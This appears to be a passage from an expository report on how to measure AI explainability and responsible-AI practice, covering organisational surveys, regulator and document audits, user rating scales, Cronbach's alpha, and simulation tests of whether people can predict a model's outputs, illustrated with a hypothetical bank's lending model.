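The 2025 panel rated its capability at 7.4 out of 10 on average and scored 43 out of 100 on the index. The survey's publisher later put a version of the index online as a self-assessment tool. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* gives results for nearly 250 organisations that completed it. They averaged 44 on the index but rated their capability at only 5.9 on average.

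The two groups may have answered different questions. The panel rated its "current capability to design and build a responsible AI system". Tool users rated their ability to use AI responsibly, according to the article, which paraphrases their question without giving the exact wording. A company that buys all its AI might answer the two questions differently, though it isn't obvious that asking about use would produce the lower rating.

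The two groups probably had different motives too. Panel members answered a survey that a research company sent them, whereas tool users went looking for an assessment. Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* (2025) promises tool users a comparison with their peers and guidance on next steps. Flattering answers would make that guidance less useful. People who already doubt their organisation may also be more likely to seek out such a tool.

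Differences in maturity between the tool users and the panel explain little of the drop. Among tool users, 31% were in the lowest maturity group and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% of the panel. The panel's average self-rating was 6.5 in the lowest group, 7.3 and 7.9 in the two middle groups, and 8.0 in the highest. If tool users in each group had rated themselves as the panel did, their average would have been between 7.2 and 7.5. Their actual average was lower than that of even the panel's least mature group.

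Fifth Quadrant conclude that tool users are "not overstating their progress", because their self-rating of 5.9 out of 10 is close to their measured maturity of 44 out of 100. But the two scales have no common unit. The index also gives half credit for plans, so scoring only the practices already in place would lower the 44 and make the same users look overconfident. A better test would give half of each group one wording and half the other. If the wording caused the difference, the difference would appear within both groups.

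### What a regulator found in lenders' files

ASIC could ask the 23 licensees for more than ratings. It had them list every use of AI that affected consumers as of December 2023, which produced 624 entries, and requested documents on their strategies, policies and practices. In June 2024 it met 12 of the licensees to go through the details.

No licensee appeared to have specific arrangements for contesting decisions involving AI. Some pointed to their ordinary dispute process, but ASIC noted that customers would not necessarily know AI was involved. Only ten had written requirements or principles about telling consumers about AI use, and some of these just prompted staff to consider whether to disclose it.

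This finding may be compatible with the panel survey, in which 36% of organisations reported a formal challenge process. The samples and dates differ, and both results could be right even about the same firm. A manager with a general complaints procedure could reasonably tick the survey item, while a regulator looking for a process specific to AI would find none.

The meetings and documents also showed that licensees meant different things by "human in the loop", which most of them said they had for most of their models. At some, a person made each decision with the model's output in front of them. At others, staff reviewed only the exceptions, helped to train the model or tested it from time to time. An applicant's chance of getting a person to reconsider a refusal is very different in each case, but all of these firms could have ticked the same box on a questionnaire.

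One lender used a model from a third-party platform to predict which applicants would default, and could refuse credit or offer less based on the score. About ten months after the lender started using the model, an internal report to a senior committee called it a "black box with no ability to explain the variables in the scorecard". The lender kept using the model for several more months before switching to a simpler one it could explain.

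The lender reported ten AI uses in all. A manager thinking of some of the others could have agreed that the firm could explain its algorithms. The lender's own files revealed the problem, which no agreement scale would have done. But records can be incomplete. Another licensee discovered, while answering the regulator's questions, that some models were missing from its official register.

ASIC chose licensees it thought likely to use AI, so its findings don't give rates for the whole industry. The data also predate much of the growth in generative AI. ASIC did not test how individual models affected consumers. It judged that most models then in use relied on established techniques with explainable results, but this judgement concerns the type of model, and nobody checked whether customers received an explanation.

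### Checking public statements

Outsiders rarely have a regulator's powers, but they can check what organisations publish. Australian government policy required most federal agencies to post an AI transparency statement on their websites by February 2025, describing how they use AI and what safeguards they have in place. These statements are evidence of transparency, not explainability, but anyone can use them to check a claim of compliance.

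Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, checked compliance with an Australian government policy requiring AI transparency statements. They did this for ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, gave them a list of 92 bodies that it considered bound by the policy. The researchers understood that the agency regarded all 92 as compliant, but they could find neither a website nor a statement for one of them, a preventive health agency that had ceased operations in 2014. They also identified 30 bodies outside the list that might be bound by the policy but for which they could find no statement.

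Checking documents removes the respondent's optimism, but the checker still has to decide what to count. For Australian government AI transparency statements, the compliance rate depends on which agencies have to publish one. Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025), in *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, found 101 links among 224 agencies, a rate of about 45%, but warned that some of those agencies were free not to publish. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, also found 101 statements but counted only 173 agencies as bound, which makes the rate 58%. The agency's own list implied a rate of 100%.

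A statement can also meet every requirement and give the reader almost no information. Weatherall and colleagues, who read 110 statements, call this "literal compliance". The official standard required agencies to classify uses in which the public might interact directly with AI, or feel a significant impact from it, without human review. In 19 statements, including the Treasury's, agencies repeated or paraphrased that wording to say they had no such uses. A reader can't tell from the Treasury's statement whether the public never deals with its AI, whether the AI has only minor effects, or whether it has major effects and a person checks them.

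The researchers blame the standard for this because it combines three questions. They recommend that agencies report separately on whether the public interacts with their AI, whether it significantly affects people and whether it makes any decisions without a person. Another 14 statements did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI.

Pan and colleagues measured how readable the statements were. The median statement required a college-level reading ability, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. They also had the language model GPT-5 give each statement one point for each of four plain-language qualities. To check these scores, a researcher scored ten of the statements by hand and found substantial agreement. The statements averaged 1.55 out of 4, and none earned the point for simple words. Other public documents from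 the same government websites averaged 1.84, so the problem is mostly not specific to AI. An organisation that ticks "developed supporting materials" could have written something just as hard to read.

### Better questions and spot audits

A survey designer can prevent many of these faults by asking about one claim and one named system at a time, and by sending each question to the person who would know. For the hypothetical bank's personal-loan model, the self-rating on explanations and ways to contest could become three questions:

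| Question | Who answers | Evidence on request |
|---|---|---|
| Does every refused applicant receive the main reasons? | Head of lending | Ten recent letters, which the surveyor picks from a list of refusals |
| Can staff see which inputs affected a particular estimate? | Data scientist | The attribution scores for the same ten applicants |
| Can an applicant ask a person to review a refusal? | Complaints manager | The written procedure and last year's log of reviews |

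The surveyor should choose the letters, because the bank would otherwise send its best ones. The log is better evidence than the procedure, because it shows whether anyone has used the process and whether a review has ever changed a decision. For a bought-in model, the designer should add a question about what the vendor has disclosed, with the technical documentation as evidence.

Existing tools contain parts of this design. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) built a set of AI risk questions that links each broad question to narrower ones, so a designer can keep a headline topic without asking about all of it at once. The instructions for the *RAI Maturity Assessment Tool* from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, allow an organisation to select a maturity level only if it meets all the criteria for that level and the ones below it. A bank could not reach a higher level by offsetting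 poor explanations with a good appeals process.

The feedback form in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B* asks for the name of the AI use case and the number of people who helped complete the assessment. The *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft* sets out four responsible roles that one person may not combine. Separate answers are more informative than a joint one, because a disagreement between the data scientist and the complaints manager shows the surveyor which answers to check.

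Asking every organisation for evidence on every item would be expensive, so a surveyor can audit a random sample instead. Suppose 42% of organisations in a survey report having explanatory materials. The surveyor asks 20 of them for the materials and finds that 12 have something that covers a system in use and that a customer could follow. The surveyor also checks 20 that answered no, and finds that two have suitable materials that the respondent didn't know about. The corrected estimate is

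0.42 × 12/20 + 0.58 × 2/20 = 0.31

or 31% of organisations. Auditing only those that answered yes would have given 25%, because it would have missed materials in the other group. With so few audits the result is rough. Twelve out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so the surveyor should publish a range and, with more money, audit more organisations.

The same approach works within a single organisation. If three of the bank's ten customer-facing systems lack explanations, an auditor who picks two at random has a 53% chance of finding at least one of them. Picking three raises the chance to 71%. The surveyor should announce the audits before anyone answers, but choose the systems afterwards. Managers who know that someone may ask for the letters will probably look at a few of them before ticking the box.

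## Asking users to rate an explanation

An audit can confirm that the hypothetical bank sends every refused applicant a letter with reasons, but it won't show what applicants make of the letter. The cheapest way to find out is to ask them. The bank already asks applicants to rate one statement, "I understand why the bank turned me down", from 1 to 5.

Researchers who want firmer evidence use a scale, which is a set of related items whose ratings they add up or average. This reduces the effect of one badly worded item and lets them check whether ratings are consistent across items. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) accept in *Perceived System Predictability* that an improvised question may be valid, but point out that there is no evidence of this until someone tests it.

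### Four rating scales

Robert Hoffman and colleagues published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in 2018. Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale in 2020, adapting a common usability questionnaire to explanations, mainly for medicine. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) combined items based on both scales with items from usability research and some of their own. The Perceived System Predictability scale, by Schuff and colleagues, is the newest of the four.

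| Scale | Subject | Sample item | Response format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Satisfaction with an explanation, including its detail, completeness and usefulness | "From the explanation, I know how the [tool] works" | 5 points, from disagreement to agreement |
| System Causability Scale | How well an explanation conveys causes to its user | "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations" | 10 items, 5 points |
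| Silva explainability survey | Whether users find explanations clear and usable, and could repeat the agent's reasoning | "I could not follow the agent's decision-making process" (reverse-scored) | 30 items, 7 points, added up |
| Perceived System Predictability scale | How well users feel they can predict a system | "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" | 6 items, 7 points, averaged |

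All four scales record perceived understanding or something close to it, but they can give different results for the same letter. A refused applicant might find the bank's letter detailed and satisfying, yet have no idea whether paying off a credit card would get the next application approved. That applicant would rate the letter high on the first scale and low on the last.

### How researchers build a scale

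Schuff and colleagues first asked 40 crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, what it means to understand an AI system or to feel able to predict one. They then wrote 60 candidate items. Six researchers rated each item for relevance and clarity, and 21 failed.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that Hoffman and colleagues used experts' ratings to calculate a content validity ratio for nine candidate questions. The ratio compares the number of experts who call a question essential with half the panel. If 15 of 20 experts do, the ratio is (15 − 10)/10 = 0.5. It is 1 if all of them do and −1 if none do.

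Next, Schuff and colleagues had 25 crowdworkers answer the remaining items and explain their answers. Some described themselves as neutral but chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4, so the researchers gave each point a verbal label. Another 200 crowdworkers then rated the 12 items still left, and the researchers kept six.

With that many respondents, researchers can run a factor analysis, which sorts items into groups, or factors, whose ratings rise and fall together. Suppose the bank asks six questions about its letter, three on understanding and three on tone. If people who like the tone rate all three tone items highly, regardless of how they rate the understanding items, the analysis will produce two factors, and the bank should report a score for each. An item whose ratings don't rise and fall with either group may be removed.

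Schuff and colleagues wrote items on three aspects of predictability: whether users had seen enough of the system's responses, whether the system behaved consistently, and whether they could predict it overall. A one-factor model fitted the ratings about as well as a three-factor model, and scores for the three aspects correlated at about 0.9, so the researchers recommend a single average for most purposes.

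Silva and colleagues used factor analysis to shorten their survey from 30 items to 14. The analysis grouped these items into three factors, which the researchers interpreted as transparency, usability and simulatability. All five items in the transparency factor are negatively worded (for example, "I had trouble using the explanations to answer the question"), while the other nine items are positively worded. People sometimes misread a "not" or answer negative items more cautiously, so this factor may partly reflect the wording. The item about having trouble also has little to do with transparency in the sense of disclosure.

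### What Cronbach's alpha shows

Most reports on a scale include Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely its items agree with each other. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between pairs, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For five items with an average correlation of 0.74, this gives

α = (5 × 0.74) / (1 + 4 × 0.74) = 3.70 / 3.96 = 0.93

Researchers commonly treat anything above 0.7 as acceptable. The predictability scale, with six items and an average correlation of 0.80, reached 0.96.

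A high alpha is easier to get than it looks, because alpha rises with the number of items. A 30-item questionnaire would reach 0.88 even if the average correlation between items were only 0.2. Items that nearly repeat each other also raise alpha. In the predictability scale, one item is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and another is about knowing this from past responses. Anyone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other.

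Even an accurate 0.93 shows only that applicants' answers to the items are closely correlated. Five items about the tone of the bank's letter could score as high as five about the reasons. The formula doesn't take into account the lending model, the reasons in the letter or what applicants know about either. If every applicant had misread the letter, but some felt surer of their reading than others, their answers to five items about feeling sure would still be correlated.

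Alpha also depends on who answers and what they rate. The predictability scale's alpha of 0.96 came from a study in which the researchers made some versions of a system much more predictable than others. Alpha was 0.87 in their second study, which used a different system. The bank would need to calculate alpha for its own applicants instead of quoting a published figure.

### Which scales have been validated, and on whom

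Evidence that a scale is valid has to come from outside its items. One method is to give the scale to groups whose scores should differ and check whether they do. In the first study by Schuff and colleagues, each of 200 crowdworkers saw one of five versions of an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. Some versions came with fewer examples, and some gave inconsistent answers. Average scores differed clearly between the versions in six of the ten pairs, and the versions in the other four pairs were more alike.

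The second study, with 200 participants, used a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Adding random noise made the program harder to predict but did not lower the ratings. Participants may not have noticed the noise, in which case the scale recorded their perception correctly, or the scale may not be sensitive enough. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, which they couldn't do with coloured shapes.

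Researchers can also compare a new scale with existing ones. Predictability scores correlated at 0.86 with an earlier scale that covers perceived transparency, understandability and predictability, and at 0.56 with a trust scale. As the researchers hoped, the correlation was stronger with the scale on the more similar subject. But 0.86 is almost as high as the correlations between the new scale's own parts, so the new scale and the earlier one may measure much the same thing.

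The evidence for the survey by Silva and colleagues is weaker. They tested it on 286 crowdworkers who answered everyday multiple-choice questions with suggestions from a virtual agent. Survey scores had a correlation of 0.56 with trust in the agent. Silva and colleagues count this as evidence of validity, but it could also arise because people who like an agent rate everything about it highly.

Silva and colleagues' other results are more worrying. One group saw no explanations but still filled in the survey, and gave the agent an average score of 158 out of 210. The best-rated explanations, which described how a scenario would have to change for another answer to become the most likely, scored 177. A table with a probability for each answer scored only 145. Another group saw just the top figure from such a table, in a sentence such as "85% of experts agreed on this answer", and gave an average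 score of 166. These participants had less information than those who saw the table, although they may have inferred something about the answer's source from the mention of experts. Silva and colleagues left validating their 14-item version to future work.

The two older scales have other limits. Silva and colleagues point out that the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which draws on experts' views of what makes a good explanation, was not designed for untrained users. Holzinger and colleagues illustrated their scale with one doctor's ratings of a heart-risk tool, which does not validate it. None of these studies tested a scale on people who had just been refused a bank loan.

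Researchers use such scales on new groups anyway. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) ran a simulated loan-approval game with 15 participants in four explanation conditions. The seven explainability items match Hoffman's, though Sunny credits a different framework and describes the response scale as five-point in one place and seven-point in another. Average ratings rose from 2.81 with no explanation to 3.42 with a list of important factors, 3.76 with added context and 4.15 with an interactive version. With about four people per condition, one participant giving a 5 instead of a 3 would raise a group's average by half a point, which is more than the rise from the list to added context or from added context to the interactive version.

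### What healthcare researchers ask

Many researchers don't use a published scale. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI models. Most research teams wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused a question from an earlier study.

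The reviewers' list of measures contains many examples of single unvalidated questions, though they did not count how many studies relied on one. Only one of the list's eight entries for satisfaction names a published scale, Hoffman's. The others include "Does it look good?" and a question about whether participants would recommend the system to a colleague. NASA-TLX has been a standard questionnaire for mental effort since the 1980s, but only five of the 20 studies that evaluated mental effort used it, and in nine the researchers wrote their own. Of the 33 studies that evaluated understanding, 17 relied only on what users said about themselves.

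A hospital choosing between two diagnostic tools can't compare their published ratings, because a 4 for how good an explanation looks doesn't mean the same as a 4 for how useful it is. Few of these studies could have validated their questions. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, which is far too few for a factor analysis.

### Explanations that carry no information

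If satisfaction ratings measured the quality of an explanation, uninformative explanations should get low ratings. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people accepted an uninformative excuse when the inconvenience was small, and called such information "placebic". Shymanski and colleagues tested whether placebic explanations from an AI agent would also satisfy people.

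They gave 189 people in the US the task of choosing the best age for someone to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. Starting later brings higher monthly payments but fewer years of them. Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each answer. They fell into three groups of 63, according to what else they saw:

- One group saw no explanation.
- Another saw placebic explanations, such as a statement that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The answer on the screen already implied this.
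- The third saw what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as that this person would live long and should therefore file later to get higher payments. Participants could apply this reasoning to other cases.

Everyone then worked through ten new scenarios without explanations. The average error was 2.52 years in the actionable group, 2.87 in the group without explanations and 3.05 in the placebic group. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant. The evidence that actionable explanations are better than none is more mixed. The actionable group earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than the group without explanations, but its average error was not significantly lower. The bonus dropped to zero at four years of error, so errors beyond that did not reduce it further.

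Afterwards, the two groups with explanations rated the agent on a 7-point scale. Their satisfaction differed by 0.04 standard deviations, and the researchers narrowly ruled out a difference of half a point. A company comparing the two agents by satisfaction would have found no reason to prefer the one people learned from.

The wording of the items may explain part of this. Two of the three satisfaction items asked whether participants enjoyed the agent or working with it, and only one mentioned explanations. Three other items asked whether the explanations had helped, for example by giving useful insight for future scenarios. Those ratings favoured the actionable explanations by 0.30 standard deviations, but with 126 raters the researchers could neither confirm a difference nor rule out one as large as half a point. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against asking people whether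 they liked an explanation than against asking whether it helped. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, and these described pension rules rather than a model's inner workings.

### When a rating is the right measure

A rating is the right way to measure people's perceptions. If the bank wants to know whether applicants feel fairly treated, or whether staff find a new screen tiresome, it has to ask them. Perceptions can also affect what people do next. Schuff and colleagues cite research in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less, which could discourage them from choosing the better method. The bank could have the same problem with a letter that explains more but takes effort to read, and it would need both a rating and a test to notice.

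Ratings are also useful for choosing between explanations that are equally accurate. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, a study of software for grading prostate cancer, asked users the same five-point questions about each of five explanation methods, then had them rank the methods by usefulness. The ranking shows which methods a user prefers even if they rate every method a 5. The study also randomised the order of the methods so that none benefited from coming first.

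The bank can use the placebic design to find out what its ratings measure. It can ask volunteers to read an invented refusal, since it shouldn't send real applicants an empty letter. Half of the volunteers would get the main reasons, and the other half a letter stating that the bank had considered the applicant's income, debts and employment. If both groups give the letter 4.4 for "I understand why the bank turned me down", the bank should stop reporting that figure as a measure of understanding.

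## Testing what users can do with an explanation

The hypothetical bank's volunteers might rate a letter with reasons the same as a letter without them. To find out whether the volunteers learned anything about the lending model from the reasons, the bank has to give them a task with right and wrong answers. Researchers mostly use five kinds of task, and people can do well at each of them without understanding the model.

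### Five tasks

| Task | What participants see | What the researcher hides | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A new application | The model's decision | Predicting that decision |
| Counterfactual simulation | An application, the model's decision and a changed version of the application | The decision on the changed version | Predicting that decision |
| Error detection | An application and the model's decision | Whether the decision was right | Rejecting wrong decisions and accepting right ones |
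| Stating the rule | A series of applications and decisions | How the model decides | Naming the inputs that matter and their effect |
| Real decision | An application and the model's estimate | Whether the applicant repaid | Lending to people who repay |

In forward simulation, the explanation can reveal the answer. In the bank's own test, applicants saw the attribution scores for each application they had to judge. Anyone who noticed that a negative total usually meant refusal could have predicted the decisions by adding up the scores, without learning how the model treats debt or income. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another.

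Participants can also predict a model's outputs by being good at the task themselves. Suppose the model judges 18 of 20 loan applicants correctly and a loan officer judges all 20 correctly. Her answers match the model's 18 times, even if she knows nothing about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions. With ten of each, the loan officer would match the model only ten times.

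In counterfactual simulation, the easiest shortcut is to assume that the model's answer stays the same. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer changed versions of yes-or-no questions. Before seeing any explanation, volunteers were right 82% of the time when the change only replaced a word such as "all" with "some", but 36% of the time, worse than guessing, when the change overturned an assumption in the question. Hase and Bansal ensured that each change had a 50% chance of altering the model's prediction, so that assuming no change would be right only half the time.

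In another version of this task, participants make the change themselves. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked people to edit one attribute so that the model's output would switch. A volunteer at the bank could often do this by cutting an applicant's debt to zero, without knowing the debt level at which the output switches. The bank should therefore record the size of each change as well as whether it worked.

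Error detection has a similar problem. If a model is right nine times out of ten, someone who accepts all its decisions will score 90%. The bank should report separately how many wrong decisions volunteers reject and how many right ones they accept. Even then, volunteers might recognise a bad refusal from their own experience of borrowing, without help from the explanation.

People asked to state a model's rule can give a plausible answer from common sense. For example, anyone could guess that a lending model considers debt. Researchers therefore need to use a model whose rule is known to them but not obvious, or offer a choice between rules that sound equally likely. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a 2017 paper, 50 people looked at heat maps and judged whether a model relied more on an image or on the caption inside it. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would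 give 50%. Failing to state the rule doesn't prove a lack of understanding, because people can learn a pattern that they can't put into words. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, only 12 of the 23 people who predicted best with fully correct explanations could name the rule.

A real decision is the task closest to what the bank cares about, but participants can do as well as the model by copying it. The researcher therefore has to compare people who see only the model's output with people who also see an explanation. Participants should be people who would make such decisions at work. When Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues screened 274 papers on healthcare applications for their review, they excluded 84 that had no user study and another 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as laypeople judging breast cancer predictions. The test cases would also have to be loans the bank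 granted, since it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### How many correct answers beat guessing

Suppose a volunteer predicts the model's decisions on 20 applications, half of which it approves, and gets 14 right. That sounds respectable, but a person who flips a coin for each application will get 14 or more right surprisingly often. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers, and the number with exactly *k* right is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 20. Adding these up gives:

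| Correct answers | Sequences | Probability when guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 60,460 | 5.8% |
| 15 or more | 21,700 | 2.1% |

By convention, researchers treat a score as better than chance if guessing would produce a score at least that high less than 5% of the time. The volunteer therefore needs 15. The test is one-sided because only high scores count as evidence of understanding.

The threshold will pass some people who are guessing and fail some who can usually predict the model's decisions. If 200 people guess their way through the test, about four will pass. Someone who can predict 69% of the decisions on average will reach 15 correct answers in fewer than four out of ten attempts. A test with 40 applications would be fairer to that person, because the threshold would drop from 75% correct to 65%, or 26 correct answers.

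Accuracy also looks more impressive than it is when guessing already earns half the points. A chance-corrected score shows how far people got from guessing to perfection:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Baer and colleagues' participants averaged 69% when the explanations were fully correct. Their corrected score is (0.69 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.38, or 38% of the way from chance to perfect. The bank's applicants, who got 11 of 20 correct, had a corrected score of 10%. In a test with four equally likely answers, chance would be 25%, so 69% correct would give a higher corrected score of 59%.

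An average of 69% could mean that everyone learned a little, or that 38% of people understood the model perfectly and the rest guessed. The bank should publish the spread of individual scores along with the average, because a letter that helps everyone slightly needs a different fix from one that helps some readers a lot and the rest not at all.

Another weakness of two-way answers is that they count a hesitant guess the same as a confident one. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) describes a "balls and bins" question that records how likely participants think each label is. This can detect smaller differences between explanations than a single choice can.

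The guessing rate itself can be wrong. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to compare pairs of models that estimated Airbnb prices. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Participants looked at bar charts of each model's important features and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. The researchers scored both models on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right choice.

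Each participant made ten choices. Some saw charts of SHAP scores, and others saw the weights of ridge or lasso regression, two simple models that many researchers consider readable. A control group saw random bars. The "dense" data had 19 numerical features, and the "sparse" data had eight more features, most of them categorical.

| Charts shown | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
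| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random bars carry no information, so the control group would be expected to score about 50% on sparse data, but it scored 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy gives the right answer in five of the ten dense comparisons and six of the ten sparse ones, which fits the control group's scores. On sparse data, the SHAP group got 39% of the way from 50% to a perfect score, but only 23% of the way when measured from the control group's score.

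The results also count against the common assumptions that simple models are easier to interpret and that any explanation is better than none. Ridge had the best score on dense data but did worse than random bars on sparse data. A researcher who had tested only one data set could have recommended ridge or rejected it, depending on which.

### Training, control groups and prior knowledge

*ConSim* (2025) divides a simulation test into three phases: participants read a description of the task, study examples with the model's predictions, and predict the model's output on new examples. Some researchers use a language model in place of people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can make its predictions without using the explanation.

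People need the second phase because they can't predict what an unfamiliar model will do without seeing examples of its behavior. But they learn something from the examples even without explanations. A volunteer who sees twenty loan decisions might notice that the model rejects nearly everyone with large debts. A control group should therefore study the same examples for the same amount of time, without explanations.

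Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how much people learn this way. They had 1,150 people recruited online predict how a model would classify photographs. Participants studied five photographs, took a seven-question test, and repeated this twice with new photographs. Some participants saw explanations while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. In a task with two kinds of leaf, people who never saw an explanation predicted the model correctly 70% of the time in the first test and 79% in the last. Without this group, the researchers might have credited the explanations with that improvement.

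Another group saw heat maps made without the model, which highlighted eye-catching parts of the photograph. If any coloured overlay makes people concentrate harder, this group should do better than the group that saw no explanations. Each person took part in only one condition, so practice in one condition could not improve their results in another.

Photographs create a further problem because participants already know what they show. If a model usually recognises wolves, a participant can recognise a wolf and predict the model's answer without having learned anything about the model. Colin and colleagues therefore used a model that told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow, and chose a set of photographs in which it had misclassified half the animals. Someone who relied on recognising the animals would predict the model's answer correctly only half the time. Researchers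 can also use artificial data, as Baer and colleagues did, or hide what the categories mean. In a preliminary study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2".

With these precautions in place, some explanations helped. In the last husky test, people trained with Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, predicted the model correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those without explanations and 61% for those with the uninformative maps. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect prediction scores 100%, the Grad-CAM group scored 68% and the group without explanations scored 26%. People trained with three of the six methods did better than those without explanations by a statistically significant margin.

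Three methods also helped with leaves, but of these only SmoothGrad had helped with huskies. Grad-CAM's advantage on leaves was not significant. In a third task, where the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of the six methods helped. Higher faithfulness scores were not associated with greater usefulness to participants either.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image a model uses, but not which features of those parts matter. People can spot the model's mistake when the snow behind a husky is highlighted, but highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show them whether the ears' shape, size or colour matters. The finding that the methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike supports this. The bank's explanations could have the same weakness, because a letter that mentions "years in the job" doesn't specify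 how many years would be enough.

### How much explanations improve prediction

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One of the two models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

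For forward simulation, students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. For counterfactual simulation, they predicted the output for a changed input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. This design shows how much each person improves, but Colin and colleagues object that the round with explanations always comes second, when practice can also raise scores.

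Only two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant. LIME, a feature-attribution method that approximates the model with a simple weighted sum near one input, raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20) from a baseline of about 71%. Showing students a prototype, meaning a similar known case, raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 10 points (1 to 18). The 20 comparisons came from grouping the same data in two ways, and about one would be expected to be significant even if no method worked. The other methods may have had effects that the study was too small to detect.

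The counterfactual tests also suggest why explanations fail. One method attributed a positive verdict on a film review to the word "bittersweet". The changed review replaced that word with "teary" and included other edits, so the explanation, which only covered reviews containing "bittersweet", no longer applied. Students needed to know what would make the verdict negative, which the explanation did not cover.

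Some students also found it hard to remember what they had learned, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues examined this more closely in a 2026 experiment. They taught 340 people about a model that classified either wines or mushrooms. One group saw rules in the form of a decision tree, another saw a weight for each attribute, and a third saw a mixture. Everyone made 40 forward predictions, with the explanation on screen for some and hidden for others.

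For mushrooms, people given rules were right 79% of the time with the rules in view and 64% of the time without them. People given weights were right 66% of the time with the weights in view, and did about as well without them. A test that leaves explanations on screen may therefore partly measure how well people can follow a diagram, which is fine if the bank's clerks will always have the diagram in front of them.

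Both groups struggled to reverse the model's output by editing an attribute. On wines, 44% of the weights group's edits worked, compared with 27% of the rules group's. It isn't obvious how often random edits would work, since that depends on the model and the case. The explanations were also simplified approximations that agreed with the model on 90% of the original cases, so an edit that changed the explanation's prediction might not change the model's. These results probably overstate how well the general public would do, because the researchers excluded 300 more people who failed a comprehension check.

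Hong and Roth tested a newer kind of explanation, in which a language model describes its own reasoning. Volunteers' accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers rose from 61% to 63% when they saw its explanations, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. With 28 volunteers, a gain of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the changed question. At other times they distracted people. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

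### Predicting a model and deciding well with it

A bank wants its loan officers to make good loans, so an explanation that helps them predict the model's output but doesn't improve their lending may be of little use to it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers should value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. They cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with AI.

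Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision maker who knows how every detail of a loan application relates to repayment. An explanation would not help this person, because software computes it from the application and the model's output, so it contains no new information about the applicant. Explanations can help real people only because people overlook or misuse information they already have. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend calculating, before any experiment, how much decisions could improve. If loan officers already make 90 good decisions out of 100, and perfect use of the applications would allow 91, no explanation can help much.

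The best evidence that an explanation can affect prediction and decision making differently comes from an older paper. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. In the first, 1,250 people saw eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. All four versions of the model gave the same estimates for ordinary apartments, so any difference between those groups came from the presentation.

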